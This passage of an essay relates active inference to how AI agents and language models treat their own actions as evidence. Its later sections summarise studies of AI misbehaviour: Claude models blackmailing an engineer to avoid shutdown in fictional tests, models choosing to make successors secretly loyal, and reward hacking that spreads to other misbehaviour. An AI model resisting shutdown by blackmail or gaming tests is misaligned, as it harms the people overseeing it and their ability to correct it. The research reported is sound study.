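| 0.90 | 1.36 | 2.30 | 72% |
| 0.99 | 3.19 | 4.61 | 81% |

In every row, she expects to fail. A stronger preference for standing makes her more likely to try but doesn't make her more hopeful, so the planning model can describe someone who wants to stand and expects to fail. It can also handle the doctor's warning, which adds torn stitches to the outcomes she expects from standing. She can give that outcome a low preference from the start.

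In the first row, the patient prefers sitting to standing by nine to one, yet she tries to stand slightly more than half the time. A utility-maximising agent whose only preference was for sitting would stay seated. The planning agent compares whole distributions, so a preferred probability of 0.10 works like an expectation that she will be standing a tenth of the time. Trying to stand, which succeeds 20% of the time, comes closer to that than never standing does. The agent's preferences therefore still function partly as predictions.

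Smith and colleagues also simulated an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, to show that the theory can distinguish a drive for information from a drive for reward. The patient might try to stand partly to find out how weak her legs are. The example above leaves out this motive because it treats the 20% as known.

### Desire under another name

Junker and colleagues argue that this planning agent has what amount to desires. Standard versions of the model store beliefs about how the world works in two tables of numbers and preferred outcomes in a third. An agent that prefers to see red can explore a world where everything is blue, learn that it will see only blue, and still prefer red. Likewise, the patient could fail to stand five times, lower her estimate of her chances, and want to stand as much as before. Her preferences function as desires are supposed to, because they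 guide her choices and evidence about her legs doesn't change them.

Some supporters of the theory reject this description. In a 2022 textbook that Junker and colleagues quote, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston say that a preference is simply a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" here means only a probability distribution, which works as a belief or a desire depending on how the agent uses it.

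The modellers' methods support this answer. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* uses a softmax formula to convert the reward for each outcome into an agent's "prior beliefs". If standing is worth 2.2 units more than sitting, the softmax at its simplest setting gives standing a probability of 0.9 and sitting 0.1. *Hierarchical Active Inference* describes the reverse step, in which an outcome's value is the logarithm of its prior probability. Since the conversion works in both directions, the word "belief" adds nothing to the model's predictions. *Active Inference* (2026), which proposes using the theory to assess agency in AI systems, calls the preferences "desire-like".

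*Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* shows why the word can mislead. It defines goals as outcomes that people "realistically expect (hope)" to reach, but the patient hopes to stand without realistically expecting to.

Calling a preference a belief would matter if preferences changed in the same way as beliefs. Sajid and colleagues built a model that learns from experience to prefer the outcomes it meets most often. By that rule, after three weeks of sitting, the patient would come to prefer sitting. In one of their simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory must either use one learning rule for everything and explain wanting badly, or include a separate way of learning what is valuable, as reinforcement learning does.

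Smith and colleagues' reply seems to answer the main objection, but only by giving up the claim that a goal is just a firmly held prediction. Yon and colleagues had already suggested that models with separate predictions about the world and about possible actions could restore the distinction between beliefs and goals. They said they would welcome that step, but added that it would limit the aim of explaining animals and viruses by the same principle.

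The reply is less successful with the clinical examples. The model can represent a person with an addiction as having a strong preference for taking a drug and a low expectation of enjoying it, but it can represent almost any combination of this kind, so it doesn't explain why this one occurs. Compulsions are even harder to explain, because if someone believes that an action will change nothing, acting and not acting get the same score and the model produces no urge to act. Modellers could add a habit, or treat the action itself as a preferred outcome. Krupnik goes further and accepts that disorders of motivation are "subjectively desired" despite the suffering they cause.

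The reply also leaves the problem at the lower level unsolved. Krupnik notes that an agent carries out its plans through "merely reflexive" mechanisms, which still require the brain to discount the evidence that the body is not moving. Once the patient decides to try, this level has to predict firmly that she is rising, even though the planning level gives that only a 20% chance. In a hierarchical model, a higher level normally supplies the expectations for the level below, so a low probability at the planning level should produce a weak prediction and a weak push. For the patient to push hard, the planning level has to send down a prediction of what she would feel if the attempt worked, without factoring in the low chance that it will. That prediction looks a lot like an instruction. Vance's alternative avoids this difficulty by keeping motor commands separate from predictions.

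### Misjudging the senses in order to move

Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, accepts active inference and draws an odd conclusion from it. We can set out the argument in five premises:

1. A movement can start only if the brain lowers its estimate of how precise the signals from the body are.
2. The brain lowers this estimate however noisy the signals really are, so just before a movement the estimate is too low.
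3. The estimate represents the signals' precision, so it can be wrong.
4. The error is useful, it is useful reliably, and it isn't a side effect of something else that is useful.
5. Active inference is the best available explanation of how people act.

The first four premises imply that if active inference is true, action depends on a systematic and beneficial misrepresentation. The fifth is Wiese's reason for believing that action does depend on one. When the patient is about to stand, her receptors accurately signal that she is sitting, but her brain has to treat those signals as unreliable.

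The third premise matters because a gain that merely switched signals on and off wouldn't represent anything, and so couldn't be mistaken. Wiese replies that attenuation is graded, since people in the force-matching task still feel the force they produce, though with less certainty. But a graded control doesn't necessarily represent anything either. A dimmer, for example, doesn't represent how good the light is. In the equations, the gain is an inverse variance, so it does represent how reliable the signal is. It is harder to show that a gain in the spinal cord or cortex does too.

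Wiese defends the fourth premise by comparing different kinds of error. A watch that loses a few seconds a day is good enough, but an accurate one would be better. Parents who overrate their children may be different, because if the illusion makes them better parents, correcting it would remove the benefit. Wiese thinks the precision estimates resemble the parents' illusion. If the patient's brain judged her senses accurately, she would stay on the bed. A firmer prediction might get her up, but she could then wrongly infer that something was pushing her down, as the simulated agent did when it pressed on its own hand.

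The first premise looks the most doubtful. In the simulations and calculations described earlier, a lasting intention or strong reflexes could produce movement even when the senses were precise. If attenuation only makes movement easier or prevents some false inferences, the misrepresentation may be useful but not necessary.

Wiese supports the fifth premise partly with experiments on tickling. Blakemore and colleagues found that people could tickle themselves better when a robot disturbed the movement. In 2015, Van Doorn and colleagues introduced disturbances that participants didn't notice, and self-tickling was no more effective than usual. Wiese suggests that the robot in the earlier study drew people's attention to the touch, which raised its precision. That is possible, but the experiments on self-touch better support the forward model, because they show that attenuation depends on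 when and where people expect contact.

A defender might say that the brain doesn't misrepresent anything, because the prediction concerns the near future. "I will be standing in two seconds" is compatible with sitting now, and it becomes true if the attempt succeeds. Wiese considers a similar point about the estimate that the body is moving. Since action makes this estimate true, it may be more like a desire, and wanting hot tea isn't a mistake just because there is no tea yet. Wiese leaves that question open and bases the argument for misrepresentation on precision alone. The defender's reply doesn't affect this argument, because the brain still underestimates how reliable its sensory signals are now.

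The reply could threaten the first premise instead. If the prediction is about two seconds from now, present evidence doesn't contradict it, so the brain has no need to discount that evidence. But then the reflexes have nothing to correct either, because the motor neurons compare the prediction with the signal arriving now. The muscles contract only if the spinal cord treats the prediction as if it were about the present.

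A prediction that runs only slightly ahead of the body would be a reasonable compromise. If standing up takes two seconds at a steady speed and the prediction is always a tenth of a second ahead, the mismatch is about 5% of the movement. The prediction is then nearly true at every moment, and the brain needs to discount very little. However, the reflex gain would have to be high for such a small error to produce enough force to lift the patient's whole weight. The compromise also doesn't make her prediction of success any more reasonable, since by her own estimate it will be false four times out of five.

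### Whether people ignore their bodies when they act

Active inference treats attention as added precision, so lowering the precision of bodily signals amounts to attending away from the body. Limanowski (2017), in *(Dis-)Attending to the Body*, finds it intuitive that people attend to their goals when they act, but asks, "do I really volitionally ignore my body during movement initiation?" The patient would probably say no, because she doesn't notice herself ignoring her legs as she puts her feet flat on the floor, checks her knees, and decides to push.

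Limanowski discusses a nineteenth-century poem about a centipede that can no longer run once a toad asks which leg moves after which. The centipede wants to move, but attending to its legs stops it, much as Brown and colleagues think attention makes athletes choke. The patient may be in a similar position, because she watches her legs closely when she doesn't trust them. If the theory is right, expecting to fail could make her more likely to fail. But people also need attention to learn and supervise actions, and someone who is relearning to stand can't simply ignore her legs.

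A person can also move without wanting to. Limanowski reports an explanation of functional movement disorders in which the brain holds overconfident predictions at an intermediate level. These predictions are detailed enough to produce a movement, but no higher-level intention predicts the result, so the person doesn't experience the movement as intended. If this is right, attention can drive such a movement.

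Limanowski explains what people do notice using the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's theory of the self-model, the brain's representation of the person as a whole. People are aware of what this model represents but usually not of the processes that produce it. The patient would therefore experience herself wanting to stand and pushing with her legs, but not notice the adjustments to precision. This could explain why attenuation goes unnoticed, though it doesn't yet predict which parts of an action will be conscious.

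It also makes the centipede's problem harder to explain. If the brain normally lowers sensory precision without anything that feels like attention, we need a reason to think deliberately attending to a leg raises the same precision. Researchers could test this by asking people to attend to either a limb or the goal of a movement and measuring the brain's response to a nerve stimulus just before the movement starts. If deliberate attention does raise the same precision, attending to the limb should reduce the usual attenuation of that response, and the people with the largest reduction should be the slowest to start moving.

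## Artificial agents that treat their own actions as evidence

In active inference, an agent has to trust a prediction about its own body until the prediction comes true. Some artificial agents also act by predicting, but they learn from recordings to predict an expert's next move. Such an agent can treat a move it has just made as the expert's, and conclude that the world is in a state that would have led the expert to make that move. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this mistake self-delusion and trace it to information that the expert had and the agent lacks.

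### Two doors and a bell

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An expert who knows where it is picks the correct door 90% of the time. In Ortega and colleagues' version of this example, the expert is always right. A sequence model, which learns to predict the next item in a sequence, trains on recordings of the expert's picks and their results. The recordings don't show what the expert knew beforehand. The model correctly learns that the expert picks left half the time, and that the prize is on the left in 90% of those cases.

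Now the model has to play. It samples a pick from its prediction of the expert, which here amounts to tossing a coin, and gets left. If it treats this pick like one of the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{left}\mid\text{picks left})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}=0.9.$$

But a coin toss can't reveal where the prize is, so the right answer is still 0.5.

The expert's pick was a clue because the location of the prize influenced it, and the location had no influence on the model's pick. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat an agent's own actions as interventions, written $do(a)$. The agent calculates as if something unrelated to the prize had set the action. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize, $a$ the action and $o$ what happens next. Then

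$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta),\qquad P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta).$$

The second formula leaves out only $P(a\mid\theta)$, the chance that the expert would have acted this way. The agent still updates fully on the consequences of its action, and it still has to know what it did to interpret them.

To see the difference, suppose that picking a door rings a bell 80% of the time if the prize is behind it and 20% of the time if it isn't. The model picks the left door twice, and the bell stays silent both times. The table shows the probability the model assigns to the prize being behind the left door.

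| Stage | Own pick read as the expert's | Own pick treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before picking | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After picking left | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After the first silence | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| After picking left again, with a second silence | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In the middle column, the model is more confident after two failures than after one, because picking the left door multiplies the odds by nine each time, while each silence divides them by only four.

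Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar trap with a gambling machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. By the same arithmetic, if the model counts its own pull as evidence, even an unrewarded pull doubles the odds that the arm is the best one, relative to any other arm. In two of the three runs where the model did this, it settled on a wrong arm, and in one of them it pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds. In all three runs where it treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up pulling mostly the best arm. In those runs it was in effect using Thompson sampling, a standard method where an agent picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and acts as if it were true.

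An action can be evidence about the world even when the agent treats it as an intervention. If a host hid the prize after hearing the model's pick, and put it behind the chosen door 90% of the time, picking left really would raise the probability of left to 0.9. An agent therefore needs to know what causes what, and recordings of an expert may not show this. The problem disappears if the agent can see everything the expert saw, and it shrinks if the agent's observations soon reveal what it was missing.

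Self-delusion can also arise from a goal. If an agent assumes that it will win and infers which actions must have led to the win, it treats the assumed win as evidence about the prize. The bedridden patient's wishful thinking about her legs would be the same kind of mistake.

### Removing the action or discounting its results

Ortega and colleagues compare interventions with the efference copy, which is supposed to stop the brain from mistaking its own movements for outside events. Precision attenuation resembles an intervention less closely, because it lowers the weight of the action's results, whereas an intervention removes only the action itself from the evidence and leaves its results at full weight.

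With Gaussian noise, cutting a signal's precision to a quarter also cuts its effect on the log odds to a quarter. If the model discounted the bell by the same amount, one silence would divide the odds by about 1.4 instead of 4. A model that treated its pick as an intervention would then learn more slowly, giving the left door a probability of 0.41 instead of 0.20. A model that read its pick as the expert's would end up at 0.86 instead of 0.69. Attenuation would make self-delusion worse, because only the results can correct it.

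Attenuation can help with movement because a belief about one's own movement can help cause it. If someone firmly believes that their arm is rising, reflexes can make it rise, but believing firmly in a prize's location won't move the prize. An agent can safely discount evidence against a belief only if its own action is about to make the belief true, and only until the action has had time to work. Discounting the evidence for longer has a drawback even then. The robot that learned attenuation, for example, noticed only through prediction errors that an object had stopped following its hand.

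### Agents that don't know what they did

A brain without an efference copy may have no record of its own actions and would then have to infer them from what it senses. In *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), Torresan and colleagues compare action-aware agents, which have a record of every action they have taken, with action-unaware agents, which have none. The action-unaware agents first infer which plan they have probably been following and then decide whether to continue with it.

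Ten action-aware and ten action-unaware agents each had 100 four-step attempts to learn to reach the left arm of a T-shaped maze. At the start, none of them knew what its actions would do. All the action-aware agents were reaching the goal by attempt 33, apart from a few later lapses, and all the action-unaware agents by attempt 36, though with slightly more mistakes overall. Knowing their own actions therefore made little difference to the agents' performance in this task.

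But the maze made those actions easy to infer, because the agents could always see which tile they were on. In the game with the bell, a model without information about which door it had picked would avoid self-delusion, but it couldn't learn anything about the prize from a silence. It could infer that it had probably picked the wrong door, but not which door that was.

Action-unaware agents might also be prone to a delusion of their own. They judge whole plans, including past and future steps, and consider a plan more probable if it leads to an outcome they prefer. An agent could therefore become more confident that it had already taken the first steps of a plan because it prefers the plan's outcome. Clear observations, like those in the maze, would correct this quickly.

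### When an action really is evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents designed to use their own actions as evidence. Each agent assigns probabilities to possible "universes", complete descriptions of the agent and its surroundings. It therefore predicts its own actions along with everything else, and those actions can change its beliefs about other agents that work similarly.

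Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Suppose each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention takes the other copy's choice as given, so it does better by defecting whatever the other copy chooses. An agent that treats its choice as evidence may assign a probability $q$ to the other copy choosing the same. Cooperating is then worth $3q$ and defecting $5-4q$, so it should cooperate if $q$ is above about 0.71. Philosophers call these approaches causal and evidential decision theory and disagree about which is rational. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential one for agents of this kind.

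This is consistent with the lesson of the two doors, because the copies' choices have a common cause, the program they share, whereas nothing connects the model's coin toss to the prize. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' predictions become accurate if the agents initially give some probability to the true universe. The model in the door game fails this condition if all its hypotheses attribute its picks to someone who knows where the prize is.

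Suppose the model could also consider the hypothesis that its picks are coin tosses. Under that hypothesis, $P(a\mid\theta)$ is 0.5 wherever the prize is, so it cancels out, and treating the pick as evidence gives the same answer as treating it as an intervention. The model could learn that its picks are random if it saw the prize's location after each game. After ten games with five correct picks, that record would be about 165 times more likely under the coin-toss hypothesis than under the hypothesis of expertise. Self-delusion therefore seems to come from an agent's wrong model of itself, and treating its own actions as evidence is harmless once that model is right.

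*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. The variant predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that some action sequences would prevent it from learning even an environment that repeats each action back. However, no computer program could generate those sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose one. They show that rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment.

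### Training on the agent's own games

If the fault is a wrong self-model, training a model on its own games should help, because those games would show what happens when the model acts instead of the expert. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* with a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches never change, but those of the other five vary from game to game. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so the lock always opens once they have set the switches. A small model trained on the experts' games learns the ten fixed settings, guesses the other five, and predicts that the lock will open.

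Douglas and colleagues measured how far the model's expectation was from the truth. The gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after further training on the model's own games, with the failures labelled as failures. If the lock stays shut, these scores correspond to giving that outcome a probability of 25% and 84%. The training made the model's expectations more accurate but hardly changed its success rate, which was 16.3% before and 17.1% after. We would expect this if nothing in the new data revealed the code.

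An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion about itself from its own action. In another of their examples, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. If the recorded players chose at random, only a third of the winners started with a diamond, because few players who started with one chose two more. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would follow a first diamond with two more and win. It chooses its first move as if its later moves would be random, like those of the recorded players.

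Training an agent repeatedly on its own wins corrects this. The share of games that start with a diamond rises from a third to a half, then to two thirds and four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that such training leads to optimal play in the limit. In noughts and crosses, two rounds raised a model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first. However, their measure of the underlying mistake didn't fall steadily, so the model may still have been making the mistake even though it played better.

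### Signs of the error in language models

Language models often lack information that the writers of their training text had. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a paper, guesses "Maxwell", and then continues as if Maxwell were the author. Recent tests measure related effects, but few isolate this one.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) comes closest to showing an artificial agent treating its own action as evidence. A language model reconsidered a question with its first answer either visible or hidden, and it kept that answer more often when it was visible. When the researchers told the model that the answer came from another model of similar size, it changed its answer 33% of the time with the first answer visible and 31% with it hidden, which isn't a reliable difference. The opposite pattern would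 make more sense, because another model's answer might add information and the model's own answer can't.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to look up a number on each turn and add it to a running total. They then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often a model made a mistake on turn 100, even though starting from a wrong total didn't count against it. Larger models coped better with long histories but still did worse when those histories contained errors.

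Nothing relevant was hidden in this task, so it resembles the card game more than the doors. The model may have treated the wrong answers as a sign that it was continuing the work of someone bad at arithmetic. It is also unclear how far the model took those answers to be its own. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that models can partly distinguish their real outputs from inserted text.

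Other experiments also vary the model's earlier output. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) describes a test for models that label a speaker's emotion as the speech goes on. The researchers keep the current clip the same, insert different earlier labels, and count how often the new label changes. A change isn't always a mistake, because emotions last and the earlier label can reasonably influence the new one. Their remedy is to have the model judge the clip without seeing the earlier label, then combine that judgment with the earlier label. This keeps the earlier label from affecting how the model interprets the clip. Attenuation would have the opposite effect, because it would reduce the clip's influence on the model's existing opinion.

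According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small language models that use software tools tend to repeat a call that has just failed. As with the silent bell, the record of the action seems to influence the model more than the record of its failure. The researchers address this by blocking the exact text of the failed call. They also cite a study by Zenkri and Brock in which degrading an agent's observations raised its success on a mechanical puzzle by up to 2.85 times, because it got stuck in fewer loops. This result may support sensory attenuation, or the degraded observations may have helped simply by breaking up the repetition.

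### What kind of training helps

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, earlier errors had no effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts. This training may have made them aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. But they may also have been unaffected because they worked out each turn without looking back at their earlier answers. Deleting the history helped models that didn't reason, which favours the second explanation.

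*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. The researchers gave the same 191 partial records, each containing a failed tool call, to a model before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model corrected the call in 41.4% of cases, compared with 27.2% for the original, but still failed to correct most of them. Because both continued from the same records, the trained model didn't just face easier mistakes, though it may have known the tools better.

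Ortega and colleagues propose another kind of training, in which the agent acts and an expert then reveals what they would have done in its place. They argue that even recordings of every possible sequence of moves and results can't replace the expert. If the agent picks left where the recorded expert picked right, it could switch to a recording that starts with left, but the prize may have been behind a different door in that game. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that later methods for this problem also rely on live feedback from an expert.

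A language model can get similar feedback from a copy of itself. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe a method called on-policy self-distillation. The model attempts a problem without the solution, and a copy that has been given the solution predicts each next word of that attempt. The model then learns from its own attempt by shifting its predictions towards the copy's.

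Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, found that this can bring back the behaviour it might be expected to remove, in which a model asserts an answer without support and then argues as if it had known the answer all along. Across five sizes of model, such cases rose during training from 13 to 37 per 10,000 responses, while average accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 59.6% to 53.2%. In a variant of the training, the student also saw a complete solution, its own finished attempt, so neither side had an advantage. Late in training, models in this variant made 45% fewer unsupported claims and were about six points more accurate.

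The door game suggests why learning from one's own attempts isn't always enough. With an expert's feedback after every move, the model could learn that its own picks aren't evidence of the prize's location. But it would still be copying an expert who never needs to ask where the prize is, so it would keep picking doors and never learn to ask, even if asking carried no penalty. Rewarding it for finding the prize, instead of for matching the expert, would give it an incentive to ask.

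## Language models and forecasters whose outputs change what they predict

A language model turns a prediction into an action in fewer steps than an arm does. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. A program called a sampler then picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then predicts the next token from the longer text.

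### A word and a reach

| Step | Reaching arm, according to active inference | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction | What the muscles and joints will signal | A probability for each possible next token |
| What makes it true | Reflexes contract the muscles | The sampler picks a token |
| What comes back | Signals from the arm, after a delay | The chosen token |
| What can contradict it | An arm that is still at rest, or a heavy load | Nothing, unless someone changes the text |
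| What keeps it from acting on the world | Low reflex gain or ordinary inhibition | The software and people around the model |

This comparison comes from how the two systems work, not from an experiment. It suggests that a language model largely avoids the problem of the motionless body. Unlike an arm at rest, a word that the model hasn't written yet sends no signal, so the model has no contrary evidence to discount. Once the sampler has picked the word, the model's input confirms it.

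The problem of predicting other people remains, because a language model predicts a fraudster's email by writing one. That email can be an example for a training course or an attempt at fraud, depending on where the text goes. Chat software stops the model at the marker that ends its turn, so it doesn't go on to write the user's reply. An instruction from the model to delete a file has no effect unless another program has permission to carry it out. These controls do roughly what a low reflex gain does for an observer, but they are outside the model and usually work the same way whether the model is speaking as the assistant or playing a character.

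Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found something closer to an internal gate. Lindsey asked several of Anthropic's Claude models to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models' internal activity represented the word more strongly than when they were told not to think about it. In older models, this representation lasted until the final layer, just before the model chooses a token, and Lindsey compares it to a "motor impulse". In Claude Opus 4.1, it had faded to its normal level by then. The newer model could apparently represent a word without being pushed towards writing it, much as an observer can represent a reaching movement without making it.

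### Agents with a missing connection

In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argue that language models, which many researchers had described as passive predictors of text, already fit active inference except that they get little feedback from their actions. Their outputs are actions because people follow the plans they suggest, other programs run on their text, and websites publish it. Some of the effects reach the text that trains later models, but developers trained a new generation only about once a year, so a model hardly ever perceived what its actions had done.

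They also point out that a model receives its own words in the same stream as everyone else's. They compare this to delusions of control, in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences.

Kulveit and colleagues expected the missing connection to form in three ways, each faster than the one before. New models would train on published text written by earlier models, developers would fine-tune models on conversations with users, and eventually models would learn continuously from each exchange. They predicted that models would then become more aware of themselves, as someone watching dozens of security-camera feeds could find themselves on screen by waving. They also expected the models to develop a drive to make the world fit their predictions, even if nobody had tried to build an agent.

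Since then, developers have turned language models into agents that work on long tasks. An agent can run a program it has written, read the error message and fix the mistake, so it perceives the results of its actions within seconds. But its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay the same during the task. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in response to results, but it rewards success rather than accurate prediction. An agent trained this way to fix programs needn't have any drive to reduce prediction error.

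### Whether models recognise their own words

To test one kind of self-awareness, Lindsey asked the language model Claude to read a sentence and name the first word that came to mind, then replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test after adding the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity at a point before the answer. This time, Claude accepted the word more often and made up a reason for choosing it. Adding the pattern after the answer had no similar effect.

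The model seems to compare the word with a record of what it was about to output, somewhat as the brain, in standard accounts of motor control, compares a sensation with the one its forward model predicted. In a related test, however, the best models detected an added pattern only about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls their introspection "highly unreliable".

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for recognition without asking the model about it. They measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. Entropy is also the average surprise of the next token when the model samples from its own predictions. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 (in natural-log units), while a 90–10 split gives 0.33.

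Five models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, written by themselves and by the others. Every model's entropy was lowest on its own answers, so the effect wasn't due to some answers being easier for all the models to predict. A version of Llama that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, did not have lower entropy on the finished Llama's answers than on the others.

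The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Asvin G. and Lindsey followed one model, OLMo-3, through its later training to see when the effect appears. Recognition appeared once the model had learned from example conversations, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferred and rejected answers extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning strengthened it.

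This only partly fits the prediction that models become self-aware by observing the effects of their actions. The first two kinds of training used prepared text, so OLMo-3 began to recognise its own writing before it had learned from the results of its own actions. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training on the assistant's turns makes a model more confident in those turns, which makes its own text less surprising and its next predictions even more confident.

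Their measurements also bear on whether a language model attenuates its input while it acts. They added single tokens of varying surprise to a text and fitted the change in entropy with

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta,$$

where $H$ is the entropy beforehand, $\Delta H$ the change, and $S$ the surprise of the added token. If a model gave its input less weight while writing, the slope $a$ should be smaller then. It was about the same when a model was starting a reply as when it was reading web pages. Only $\beta$ differed, because during a reply, entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. The model seems to gain confidence as it writes without becoming less sensitive to surprises, though the test covered only the start of a reply.

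Models also seem to form something like an intention. When asked to think of a food and discuss it, Llama largely settled on one before writing its first token. If the researchers started its reply with "Haggis is", its later predictions were less certain than when they had asked it about haggis.

When asked, Llama could also report that someone else had started its reply. When Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced its stored representation of the open question with that of the question about haggis, Llama wrongly reported that an answer it had freely chosen came from someone else. They could produce this error in all eight topics they tried. The part of the representation that tracked surprise made no difference to these reports, so the mechanism behind a model's verbal judgment of authorship seems to differ from the one that changes its entropy.

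*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation in newer models. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of inserted passages that went against its usual preferences, and it never disowned its own text in that test. It often returned to its usual preference without identifying the passage as foreign. Style mainly affected whether it noticed an insertion, while the preference expressed mainly affected whether it returned to its usual one. In coding tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. The models evidently judge authorship partly by what they would normally write, rather than from a reliable record of what they wrote.

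When they weren't asked about authorship, the models almost never mentioned that someone had replaced part of a conversation. Recognizing its own outputs also wouldn't be enough to keep a model from self-delusion, because it could correctly identify the choice of the left door as its own and still treat that choice as evidence about the prize.

### What writing about AI does to AI

If a model acts by predicting what an AI assistant would do, its behaviour should depend on what it has read about AI. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alex Turner argued that this could create a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which training on essays that warn that powerful AI will have bad goals makes models more likely to adopt such goals.

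In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different text. Each model then answered thousands of two-choice questions as an AI assistant, such as whether to make its successor secretly loyal to its own goals. The researchers wrote extra documents about the scenarios in some questions but not others, which made up about 1% of the training text. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option.

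| Training text | Questions the extra documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the clearest evidence for Turner's hypothesis, because that model did better without seeing any examples of the right choice. The large improvement in the last row may not come from expectations alone, because the documents about good behaviour also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, and the model may have learned those reasons too. Documents about bad behaviour had a small effect that didn't extend to new questions.

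All the models then received the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good behaviour chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one, which a simple self-fulfilling prophecy wouldn't explain. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and a choice between two written options may not show what an agent would do.

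Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They mainly blame gaps in the models' safety training. They think that where this training gave no guidance, a model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had read about AI. In one scenario, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The improvement in alignment lasted through reinforcement learning.

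Other experiments suggest that later training can easily override such documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for assigning ships to trade routes, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. If 164 of the examples favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

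The documents also had less effect when Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of examples. In a model that didn't reason before answering, the documents raised charter-following by 8 percentage points instead of 34. A version that did reason sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between words and behaviour. They studied reward hacking, in which a model passes the tests for a task without solving it. Models that learn this sometimes start to misbehave in other ways. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to reward hack, it misbehaved more in other situations than models that hadn't been trained on the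 documents. Putting the same message in the prompt during the reward hacking training prevented the wider misbehaviour. The documents steered later learning as intended when they linked reward hacking to something new, but not when they had to replace an existing association.

What people write about AI can therefore affect how later models behave, one of the connections Kulveit and colleagues expected. But a model doesn't always carry out the predictions it states about itself.

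### Forecasts that alter events

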